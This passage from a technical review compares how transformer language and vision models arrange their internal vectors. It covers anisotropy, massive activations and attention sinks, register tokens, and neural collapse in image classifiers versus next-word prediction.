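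Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) provide better evidence about attention in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*. They compared transformers with Mamba models, which have no attention, using about 500,000 token vectors per model. A single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variance in the transformers, while the variance was spread much more evenly in the Mamba models. In Jamba2, which combines both kinds of layer, the main direction's share rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. (The paper also reports that its isotropy score rose after attention layers, which would mean the opposite and is probably a slip.) Because the share rises and falls within a single trained model, differences in training data or model size can't explain the pattern.

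Crowding into a narrow cone seems to have little effect on what the models can represent. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to recover facts such as a person's occupation from the vectors. Removing the main directions reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both kinds of model. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* found that making three language models more anisotropic tended to improve their performance across nine tasks.

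Mamba does not always look isotropic, though. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, measured an average cosine of 0.9999 between the running summaries that a small Mamba model made of ten unrelated sentences. When they averaged the model's output vectors over each sentence instead, the average cosine was 0.453. They concluded that only the running summary has this problem, but on a standard set of sentence pairs the averaged outputs also reached 0.9966. Neither result contradicts Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who studied individual tokens' vectors as they pass between layers and measured how evenly these vary. Vectors can vary evenly in every direction around their mean and still have high cosines with one another if that mean is far from the origin.

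### Why Pythia looks both isotropic and anisotropic

The published results for Pythia are based on different vectors and different measures, so Schulte and Rügamer's average cosine of about 0.8 does not necessarily contradict Machina and Mercer's findings.

| Study | Model | Vectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina and Mercer | Larger Pythia models | After the final normalisation | Isotropic |
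| Schulte and Rügamer | Pythia-6.9B | Last tokens of 10,000 passages, without the last layer | Average cosine about 0.8 |
| Brzozowski and Chung | Pythia-160M | Cluster centres at layer 6 | Average cosine 0.36 |
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Pythia-1.4B | About 500,000 tokens, at each layer | One direction dominates the variance |

Schulte and Rügamer left out the last layer because its normalisation changes the vectors drastically. Machina and Mercer credit this same step with making Pythia isotropic. The normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, so it can shrink an oversized coordinate or cancel a shared offset. This can lower the cosine similarity between two vectors from 0.8 to near zero. The two results are probably both right, and describe Pythia before and after normalisation, respectively. Comparing the same tokens before and after that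 step would test this directly.

### Comparing text and image models fairly

The table's third study is the closest to a like-for-like comparison of text and images. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) grouped each model's vectors into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between centres was 0.362 for Pythia-160M and 0.298 for DINOv2, so the two models look much alike on this measure. Both values fell to about zero after the researchers subtracted the mean, which they took as a sign that the centres spread evenly in all directions. But subtracting the mean would bring the average close to zero for almost any arrangement, so the drop doesn't show that the two sets of centres have the same shape.

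Averaging vectors usually raises the cosine as well. In the earlier example, with a shared part of squared length 4, averaging 20 tokens keeps the shared part but reduces the squared length of the individual part from 1 to 1/20. The cosine between two such averages is 0.99 instead of 0.8, and with 196 image patches it is 0.999. Comparing averaged patches with the last tokens of texts could therefore make an image model look more anisotropic even if the individual vectors had the same geometry.

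Measured similarity also depends on whether the vectors come from one input or many. *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* (2021) found an average cosine similarity above 0.7 between patches of the same image at the end of a 24-layer DeiT, but no clear rise with depth in ResNet-50. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports high values within single images in most layers of three sizes of ViT, whereas Godey and colleagues found low values for ViT when they sampled from the whole dataset. Both results can hold because patches of one photograph can share a direction that differs from the next photograph's. Llama shows a similar pattern. Viswanathan and colleagues found that cosines within a prompt rise with depth, while Schulte and Rügamer found that cosines between prompts stay near 0.2.

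For the same reason, the same cosine similarity can indicate different degrees of resemblance in two models. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026), which studies image classifiers, recommends comparing each cosine with the average for unrelated inputs in the same model and layer. A cosine of 0.82 between two photographs would suggest a close resemblance if unrelated photographs averaged 0.05, but very little resemblance if they averaged 0.8.

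An offset shared by all representations doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them, so it can't explain the rise and fall of estimated intrinsic dimension. It does affect matrix-based entropy unless the mean is subtracted, and it can change which points are nearest neighbours by cosine. Subtracting the mean from each model's representations removes the offset, but a coordinate with very high variance can still dominate the cosines, so it helps to compute each coordinate's contribution too.

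## Do a few outlier tokens dominate image models as they do language models?

Many vision transformers have a few tokens with extreme values, and they depend on these values much as language models do. In a language model the extreme values usually belong to the first token, whereas in an image model they belong to patches of plain background, which differ from picture to picture. They also appear later in the network than in language models, and some image models have none. One extreme token can make a whole token cloud look compressed when its geometry is measured.

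### Extreme values in language models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for unusually large activations in both language and vision models. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median for its layer. For a short sentence, each layer of Llama 2 7B produces about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The massive activations are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at either the first token or the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In Llama 2 13B only the first token has them, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur at words like "and" and "of".

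From the next layer on, most of the attention goes to the tokens with massive activations. A token that receives much of the attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. A head's attention weights add up to one, so they must be assigned to some tokens even when none has useful information. The tokens with massive activations contribute almost the same value to every token that attends to them, whatever the text, so their contribution works like a constant added to the result.

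Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B lowered average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 per cent and left the model unable to predict text. Performance barely changed when the researchers instead set them to their average values. The model therefore depends on these activations, but they carry no information about the particular text.

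### How spikes and sinks form

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise in the Llama and Qwen families. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the vector of almost any token towards one direction. In seven models, over 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks reach the same direction because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

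One or two early feed-forward blocks (the small networks that process each token separately) then amplify tokens that point in that direction, roughly in proportion to the square of their alignment with it. Most tokens are barely aligned and hardly change, but the first token gets enormous values. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so these values persist until blocks near the end add similar values of opposite sign. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same abrupt start at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, with attention sinks appearing one layer later.

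Normalisation connects the massive activations to the sinks. These models use pre-norm, so each block rescales a copy of every token's vector to a fixed length before processing it. For a vector with 4,096 coordinates, that length is 64. Suppose a token has values of 2,600 and −1,500 in two coordinates and about 0.2 in the others. After rescaling, the two large values are about 55 and −32, and the others are about 0.004. Rescaling leaves almost nothing specific to the token, so attention receives nearly the same vector in every text, and heads can learn to use it as a default target.

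Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether each phenomenon can occur without the other by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. In the table, lower perplexity means better prediction, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the attention heads.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
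| Second normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate that can switch off each head, depending on the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training on predictions at the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation greatly shrinks the massive activations but leaves the attention sinks. Training only on predictions with a long context makes sinks much rarer but makes the largest activation grow tenfold. The gate removes both, which suggests that sinks are a makeshift way to switch attention heads off. None of these changes worsens the model's predictions, so massive activations and sinks occur together because of common design choices, not because language requires it. Vision transformers usually normalise before each block too, so they could develop both.

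The pattern varies even among language models. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some models have additional attention sinks, which differ fundamentally from the one at the start of the text.

### Long vectors in plain backgrounds

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, often in empty parts of the picture. In the largest version of the model, most patch vectors have a length below 100 at the output, but 2.4 per cent exceed 150. These outliers are typically about ten times as long as the rest. They appear around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They tend to come from patches that closely resemble their four neighbours, such as uniform background near the edge of the picture.

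Sun, Chen and colleagues looked at individual coordinates in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. They found fewer than four massive activations per image, always in the same coordinates but at different patches. In CLIP these first appear at layer 13 of 24, much later than in Llama.

Causal attention probably explains why outlier tokens appear in different positions in the two kinds of model. It lets the first token of every text attend only to itself, whereas in most vision transformers every patch can attend to every other, so which patches become outliers depends on their content. Both kinds of model use tokens that can be overwritten with little loss of information, such as a full stop or a patch of sky. An image model may need several layers to identify redundant patches, which would explain why its outliers emerge late in the network.

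The large values seem to arise in a similar way in image and language models. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outlier patches to a small set of neurons, much as the spike in language models comes from one or two feed-forward blocks. Redirecting the output of these neurons to an extra, untrained token removes the outliers from the patches without retraining the model.

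### Which image models have them?

Darcet and colleagues found outliers in only the three largest of DINOv2's six sizes. But size alone doesn't explain them, because *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found them in small models of other families. OpenCLIP's base version had longer outlier vectors than its huge version. The table combines this paper's results with those of the two earlier studies. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and DeiT-III is a recipe for training ViTs on labels.

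| Model | Training objective | Outlier patches |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Self-distillation | No |
| DINOv2, small and base | Self-distillation | No |
| DINOv2, large | Self-distillation | Studies differ |
| DINOv2, giant | Self-distillation | Yes |
| OpenCLIP, base to giant | Image-text matching | Yes |
| DeiT-III, small to huge | Class labels | Yes |
| MAE, base and large | Masked parts | No massive activations |

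In the large DINOv2, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that attracted much attention in the last layer but whose vectors had ordinary lengths at its output. They concluded that high attention and high length are separate properties. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in that model's late layers but not in the last layer's output, which may explain this case. Attention in the last layer depends on its input, so an outlier can still attract attention there even if the layer then cancels its large values.

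The training objective doesn't determine whether a model has outliers either, since self-distillation produces models with and without them. MAE is an exception because one coordinate, number 927 in the large version, is large in every token. Diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step, seem to be similar. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports massive activations throughout their layers, and cites earlier work that found them in fixed coordinates across the image's tokens. A large value shared by every token shifts the whole cloud of tokens, as in the narrow cone, but doesn't make any one token an outlier.

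Outliers behave differently again in image transformers that merge patches as they go deeper. In one of these, PVT, Baxevanakis and colleagues could predict an outlier's position from its vector with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 38 per cent for ordinary tokens. They suggest that PVT's outliers preserve coarse spatial structure. But the outlier may simply be in the same position in every image, which would make predicting its position trivial. They defined outliers as the 2 per cent of tokens with the longest vectors, and PVT's final grid has only 49 positions, so there is about one outlier per image. If its position is fixed, it resembles the first token of a text more than it resembles DINOv2's outliers, whose positions vary.

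### Do the outlier patches store anything?

Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model reuses redundant patches as scratch space for information about the whole image. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on single patch vectors from the largest DINOv2. The classifiers identified a patch's position 42 per cent of the time for ordinary patches and 23 per cent for outliers, so outliers lose local information. But they identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79 per cent of the time from a single outlier, against 17 per cent from an ordinary patch. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy was 69 per cent from an outlier and 66 per cent from an ordinary patch.

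The loss of local information is less certain in other models. Baxevanakis and colleagues report that it extends to OpenCLIP, but their figures for position contradict this, at 8.2 per cent for outliers and 6.8 per cent for ordinary patches. Ordinary patches did do better in their test of reconstructing a patch's pixels. The outliers' advantage in classification is better supported, at about 10 points in both OpenCLIP's base version and a medium-sized DeiT-III.

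Darcet and colleagues then trained models with registers, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image and which the model discards at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches. On a standard set of photographs, the score of a method that finds objects without labels rose from 35 to 55 per cent with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

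Sun, Chen and colleagues think registers have a simpler role, which is to supply a constant, as the sinks in text do. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, the massive activations moved into one particular register, which received most of the class token's attention. Replacing every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images left ImageNet accuracy at 87.0 per cent. In CLIP, setting the massive activations to zero lowered accuracy considerably, but setting them to their average made almost no difference, as in Llama.

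These findings are compatible if an outlier consists of a few huge, constant coordinates and many ordinary ones that vary with the image. A classifier can get information about the image from the ordinary coordinates even if the rest of the model makes little use of them. The averaging experiment shows that ImageNet classification doesn't need image-specific information in the registers, perhaps because the class token already contains it. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that giving a classifier the registers in addition to the class token and the average patch didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

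*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links register features to high-level concepts but outlier features to texture and structure, so registers may not simply take over the outliers' role. It also reports that removing register features disrupts the model's representations much more than removing outlier features. This result is consistent with the averaging experiment, because removing a constant that the model relies on does harm even when the constant carries no information.

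Outlier patches may also work as sinks in the same way as in text. Darcet and colleagues observed that OpenCLIP's outliers almost vanish from the value vectors, which hold what a token passes on when others attend to it. A head that attends to such a patch therefore collects very little, so it can attend there when it has nothing useful to add.

### Image and text tokens in the same network

Vision-language models offer a closer comparison. They pass an image through a vision transformer, convert the patch vectors to the format of a language model's tokens, and place them before or among the words. The language model's layers then process both image and text.

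In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) examined 25 of these models. All inherited a massive activation at the start of the text, but only ten developed one at an image token on any of 300 photographs. This image spike used the same coordinates as the text spike but usually appeared in a deeper layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text spike appears at block 6 and the image spike at block 16. The image spike's position also varied from image to image. The contrast between text and separately trained vision transformers therefore partly reappears when text and images pass through the same layers, so differences in architecture can't fully explain it.

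The image spikes also depended on the text spike. Stopping the affected image token from attending to the text sink removed its spike on 75 to 100 per cent of images in nine of the ten models. Tiny changes to the pixels could create or remove a spike, yet the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same at least 93 per cent of the time, so the spike probably holds little that the answer depends on.

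The number of models that appear to have image spikes depends on how a spike is defined. A common definition compares a token's largest value in the inherited coordinates with the typical size of that token's values. This definition flagged at least 83 per cent of all image tokens in 21 of the 25 models. The original criterion of Sun, Chen and colleagues flagged at most 1 per cent.

Image tokens can also be outliers before they reach the language model. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguished sinks that arose in LLaVA-1.5-7B's image encoder from those that arose in its language model. The language model's sinks had large values in coordinates 1415 and 2533, inherited from Llama 2, while the encoder's had large values in 982, 2494 and 3263. Both kinds received seven to eight times as much attention as an ordinary image token. When the researchers converted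 encoder sinks to words, they often got the name of the main object in the picture. The model answered questions about the whole image well using only the encoder sinks, but it answered questions about details better without them.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, concluded nearly the opposite, that encoder sinks are redundant placeholders. They averaged the encoder sinks within each of 1,000 images and found that the averages from different images had cosine similarities above 0.99. They also report that the language model largely ignores these tokens. Removing them changed LLaVA's average score only from 52.7 to 52.8.

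The cosines are weak evidence for that. If each sink has a shared part of length 100 and an image-specific part of length 5 at right angles to it, two sinks will have a cosine of 0.998, and the smaller part can still identify the object. The removal result is stronger evidence, but it shows only that other tokens supply the same information. An encoder sink can still be enough to answer a broad question on its own. The two studies do conflict on how much attention these tokens receive, and their different thresholds for calling a token a sink (a length of 100 versus 75) seem unlikely to explain the disagreement.

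### What one long token does to entropy

Suppose an input has 100 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. The variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, so the matrix-based entropy is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6 nats. If one vector's length increases to 100, its squared length is 10,000, while the squared lengths of the other 99 add up to 99, so one direction has 99 per cent of the total. The entropy falls to 0.1 nats, equivalent to an even spread over 1.1 directions, even though the other 99 vectors haven't changed.

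Subtracting the average vector barely helps here, because the average contains only a hundredth of the long vector. Leaving out the long token restores the entropy to 4.6. A nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension would hardly change in a large cloud, since the outlier is one point among many.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, argue that this effect causes the mid-depth dip in the entropy of language models. Their theorem generalises the example. Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first token and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The largest eigenvalue is then at least

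M + αR

This follows because the largest eigenvalue is at least the total squared length along any single direction, including the first token's. If M is much larger than R, the first token's direction contains nearly all of the total squared length, so the entropy must be low.

In six language models, entropy fell at the layers where the first token's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. When the researchers removed what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token, the token's length stayed normal, the attention sinks disappeared, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This is good evidence that the massive activation causes the drop in entropy, since the rest of the model's weights were unchanged.

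They also suggest that this compression makes the middle layers useful for tasks such as classification and search, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. In the example, the other 99 tokens are exactly as spread out as before, so low entropy is no reason to expect their vectors to be better. Testing whether the content of a text is compressed would require computing the entropy without the outlier token.

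### Has anyone run the test on an image model?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested only language models, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment on an image model. The closest evidence outside text comes from Evo, a model of DNA sequences. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) describes a jump in the largest values at layer 11, along with a stronger first token and a fall in effective rank. The pattern therefore doesn't require language, but the paper did not test whether removing the large values restores the rank.

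We can estimate the drop in entropy to expect in DINOv2. If 256 patch vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, their entropy is 5.5 nats. Making five of them (2 per cent) parallel and ten times as long lowers it to 2.5 nats. This is a large drop, but much smaller than the one in Llama. In the largest version of DINOv2, the drop should begin around layer 15 of 40, where the outliers separate from the other patches. It should not occur in the smaller versions that have no outliers.

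iGPT and AIM would be more informative, because they predict parts of an image in order. AIM's entropy dips in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues attributed to autoregressive training. If AIM turns out to have a massive activation at one of its first patches, that would supply the missing step. iGPT is the cleaner case, since its first token can attend only to itself, exactly as in text.

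Until someone does this, researchers who compare token clouds should check for long tokens first. Outliers can also affect dataset clouds, depending on which vector represents each text or image. Using the last token of a text or the class token of an image usually avoids the problem, but an average over patches includes the outliers. If one photograph has three outlier patches and another has eight, their averages will differ along the outlier direction even if the rest of their patches are alike.

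## Do image classes and next words cluster in the same way?

Image classifiers that train for long enough map the training photographs of each class almost to a single point, and these points end up equally far apart. Language models do not cluster texts by next word in this way. Most of the difference seems to come from the labels, because an ImageNet photograph has one correct class, while many words can follow the same text. When a language model learns to choose among a few fixed answers, it does begin to cluster texts by answer.

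### Neural collapse in image classifiers

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, including ImageNet. They gave every class the same number of images and made 300 to 350 passes over the data, continuing long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In this late phase, the vectors in the last layer before the class scores developed four properties, together called neural collapse.

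| Property | What happens as training continues | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class collapse | The vectors of each class shrink towards their average | Spread within classes relative to spread between class averages |
| Equal spacing | The class averages become equally long and equally far apart | Variation in their lengths and in the cosines between pairs |
| Alignment | The weights that score a class point the same way as its average | Distance between the two sets of vectors after rescaling |
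| Nearest-average rule | The network picks the class whose average is closest | Share of test images on which the network and this rule disagree |

The measure of within-class collapse is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the vectors around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages themselves, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. It falls to zero as each class shrinks to a point.

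Equal spacing means that, after subtracting the overall average, the cosine between any two of the C class averages is −1/(C − 1). With three classes this is −1/2, the cosine of the 120° angle between lines from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. This is the widest angle that C vectors can all make with one another. If C vectors of length 1 all have cosine c with one another, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c can't be below −1/(C − 1).

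*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* proves that subtracting the mean forces the average cosine to about −1/(C − 1) for almost any arrangement. This does not undermine Papyan and colleagues' evidence for equal spacing, because they measured the individual cosines. Both the cosines' distance from −1/(C − 1) and their variation from pair to pair shrank during training.

The practical benefits are less certain. Test accuracy typically rose by about a third of a percentage point during the late phase of training, but on ImageNet it fell from 65.4 to 64.5 per cent for the ResNet and from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent for the DenseNet. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18's representations of its training images collapsed while those of its test images did not. It also describes settings where more collapse on the training data coincided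 with worse performance on new data.

### Why next words break the conditions

The smallest GPT-2 has about 65 times as many possible next words as it can space equally. The base-size vision transformer also has too few coordinates to space ImageNet's 1,000 classes equally, so this limit doesn't distinguish language models from vision models.

Ambiguity is a more basic obstacle. If the same text is sometimes followed by a comma and sometimes by "there", its vector belongs to both classes. Both classes could then shrink to a point only if they shared that point, which rules out equal spacing. A wider model or longer training would not help. Identical photographs with different labels would cause the same problem, but they are rare in ImageNet, whereas the same text normally has several possible next words.

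### Do language models move towards collapse anyway?

Wu and Papyan looked for a partial version of neural collapse in 230 small language models trained on TinyStories. The models had 3.4 to 205 million parameters, 1 to 12 layers and vectors of 64 to 1,024 coordinates. Most were trained for one to ten passes over the stories. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, far more than the vectors have coordinates, so the class averages can't all be equally spaced. Wu and Papyan therefore also measured how evenly the averages spread over a sphere.

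Most of the properties developed with larger model size or longer training, and most were associated with lower validation loss (the prediction error on stories held out of training). This could be because larger models are better at everything, so Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of their training data. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in validation loss among these copies that each property accounts for.

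| Property | With larger models or longer training | Among the 21 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class collapse | Spread falls sharply | 19% |
| Equal lengths | Some improvement | 3% |
| Equal angles | Angles vary more from pair to pair | 22% |
| Even spread over a sphere | Steady improvement | 49% |
| Alignment | No consistent change | 32% |
| Nearest-average rule | Closer agreement | 49% |

With several properties tested at once, only the even spread, the alignment and the nearest-average rule are convincingly linked to validation loss. The link for within-class collapse, the best-known part of the phenomenon, is borderline. The copies were also small and were trained for just one pass over the data, so larger models could behave differently.

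Part of the apparent within-class collapse may come from the way Wu and Papyan measured it. A common measure for two classes is

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2D²)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances within the classes and D is the distance between their averages. Wu and Papyan divided this by D² once more, to give extra weight to classes that are easily confused. Doubling the length of every vector leaves the common measure unchanged but cuts theirs to a quarter. Since the class averages in their models grew longer with width and training, their measure would have fallen even if the classes had not become any tighter. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* reports that this kind of measure had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the same work. The common measure shows no consistent trend across the sizes of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5.

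### Grouping by the set of possible next words

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, argue against looking for collapse by next word, because it does not minimise the training loss. They describe each text by its full set of possible next words and ask how a model arranges the texts' vectors as its loss approaches the minimum. In their analysis, the vectors for texts with the same set of possible next words end up pointing in the same direction, even when the probabilities of those words differ.

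Suppose "a cup of" is followed by "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10% of the time, and the proportions are reversed for "a pot of". To get these probabilities right, the model needs a fixed difference between its scores for "tea" and "coffee", positive after "a cup of" and negative after "a pot of". It also has to give every word that never follows either phrase a probability near zero. Softmax probabilities never reach exactly zero, so the loss keeps falling slightly as the gap between the scores of possible and impossible words grows.

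The vector for each phrase therefore has a fixed part and a part that keeps growing. If two phrases have fixed parts of length 1 that point in opposite directions, and share a growing part at right angles to them, the cosine between their vectors rises from 0.6 when the shared part has length 2 to 0.995 when it has length 20. The vectors point in increasingly similar directions, but the model can still distinguish the phrases because their fixed parts still differ.

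The analysis assumes that the vectors have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has words, and that training continues until the loss is close to its minimum. Real language models meet neither assumption. Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on a four-layer transformer with 128 coordinates, a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts taken from TinyStories. The arrangement of the transformer's vectors closely matched the one they calculated from the text alone. For example, the vector for a context ending in "boy named Timmy. Timmy" was close to the vector for one ending in "kid called Lilly. She", because similar words can follow both.

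*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) relates the overall arrangement of a language model's word and context vectors to a table of which words follow which contexts in the training text. The table has a row for each word and a column for each context, with a 1 where the word follows the context and a 0 where it doesn't. The paper subtracts each column's average, then uses singular value decomposition to split the table into independent patterns, each with a size. The model never builds this table, but its word and context vectors approximately follow the patterns, so words that can follow the same contexts end up close together. In a simplified version of training, the model learns the largest patterns first. In an artificial set of sentences about living things, the largest pattern separated plants from animals.

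The same calculation predicts neural collapse for an ordinary image dataset. If every photograph has one label and every class has the same number of photographs, each column of the table contains a single 1 and every row contains the same number of 1s. All C − 1 patterns then have the same size, so the model learns them at the same rate and spaces the classes equally. Text has a different geometry in this theory because its table is uneven.

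Wu and Papyan cite a study of image classifiers in which photographs could have several correct labels. The average vector for each combination of labels was the average of the vectors for the separate labels. Zhao and colleagues derive nearly the same rule for text in a perfectly symmetrical case, where the vector of a context points along the sum of the vectors of its possible next words. This agreement suggests that the form of the labels matters more than whether the data are images or text, though the text result is a theorem about an idealised case.

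### When almost every text is unique

A problem for this account is that nearly every long context in real training data appears word for word only once, with one next word, like a photograph with a single label. Neural collapse theory would then predict that language models arrange contexts purely by next word, with no trace of their meaning.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this case by training small transformers on artificial languages in which every input has exactly one correct answer. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs names a shade of colour and a variety of shape, and the answer is one of eight combinations, such as red circle. The answers don't indicate that red circles and red squares are related, but after 30 passes over the data, classes that shared a colour or shape were closer together. By 10,000 passes, the classes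 in the largest model had moved towards equal spacing. Language models usually make only a few passes over their data, so training may end while related contexts are still close together. The same could be true of image classifiers when training stops early, and the paper cites earlier studies in which related image classes did stay closer together.

Real language models only partly follow the second half of this pattern. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* tracks six sizes of Pythia through training and measures the share of variation in their vectors that lies between ten broad categories of next word. This share reached 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps and fell to between 5 and 7 per cent by mid-training. In four of the six sizes, it then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

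The same paper measures how far 14 finished models are from neural collapse. Variation among the vectors for contexts followed by the same word made up 79 to 91 per cent of all variation in 13 of the models and 69 per cent in the other. Under complete collapse, this share would be zero. The share hardly depended on model size, even though the largest model had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. This suggests that models do not get closer to collapse as they get larger.

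According to the paper, the remaining variation holds information about the context that the model needs to choose between similar words. A proof for the binary case shows that some variation must remain whenever context affects such a choice. The measurements only partly support this idea. In categories where word choice depends more on context, the averages for the separate words were farther apart. But the distances between these averages make up only 4 to 13 per cent of the variation, and the total variation did not follow the same pattern, so the evidence does not show what most of the variation is for.

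These figures also exaggerate the contrast with image classifiers. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on photographs that the network had processed hundreds of times, whereas a language model has processed most texts no more than a few times. Test photographs would be a fairer comparison, and their representations do not fully collapse either.

### Where clusters form in an image classifier

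Neural collapse concerns only the last layer. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues studied where clusters first appear. They passed 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes through ResNet-152 and looked for density peaks, which are regions more crowded with points than their surroundings.

The method first estimates the density at each point from the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, using the intrinsic dimension to convert this distance into a volume. A point is a peak if it is denser than all its neighbours and is not a neighbour of a denser point. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser point. If the density between two peaks barely drops below that of the lower peak, the method merges their clusters. It requires neither class labels nor a preset number of clusters.

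At the input, the photographs formed two main clusters, one light and one dark. By layer 34, these had merged into a single cluster with a few very plain pictures at its centre, one of which was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 others. Two large clusters had appeared by layer 97, and over the following layers one came to consist mainly of animals and the other of man-made objects. They still contained 97 per cent of the photographs at layer 142, but then broke up within a few layers, first into groups such as insects, birds and ships, and finally into separate classes. The share of a photograph's neighbours in its own class rose from 0.10 at layer 142 to 0.72 near the output.

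The single cluster at layer 34 is the least certain of these results. Density estimates become unreliable above roughly 15 to 20 dimensions, and the estimated intrinsic dimension of ResNets peaks at over 100, at about this layer in ResNet-152. The late separation of the classes is more certain, because it was measured by counting neighbours of the same class, which doesn't require a density estimate. That count also rose sharply near the end of the other ResNet and VGG models.

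At the output, related classes were still close together. Breeds of dog, for example, formed a group of neighbouring peaks. Under neural collapse, the classes would be equally spaced, but Doimo and colleagues used a standard pretrained network, which may not have been trained long enough to lose these relationships.

A vision transformer also separates its classes in its last layers. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-III*, trained a small 12-layer ViT on 100 ImageNet classes and divided the spread between class averages by the spread within classes. This ratio was similar in most layers and then rose steeply in the last two. They used only 1,000 validation images, or about ten per class, so chance differences between the averages would produce a ratio of about 0.11 even if the classes did not differ. But chance would raise the ratio by a similar amount at every layer, so it can't explain the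 late increase. They also report that the class averages moved apart during training, which is weaker evidence because distances grow whenever the vectors get longer.

### Where clusters form in a language model

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) applied the density method to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral as they answered 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It used the vector of the last token, from which the model predicts the letter of the answer. Each model answered the questions without examples, with up to five solved examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on similar questions.

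The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the subjects and with the answer letters. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The table gives the highest values for subjects, which came from the early layers, and typical values for answers in the later layers.

| Model | Subject, no examples | Subject, five examples | Answer, five examples | Answer, after fine-tuning |
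|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | About 0.25 | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | About 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | About 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | About 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | Below 0.18 | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | About 0.20 |

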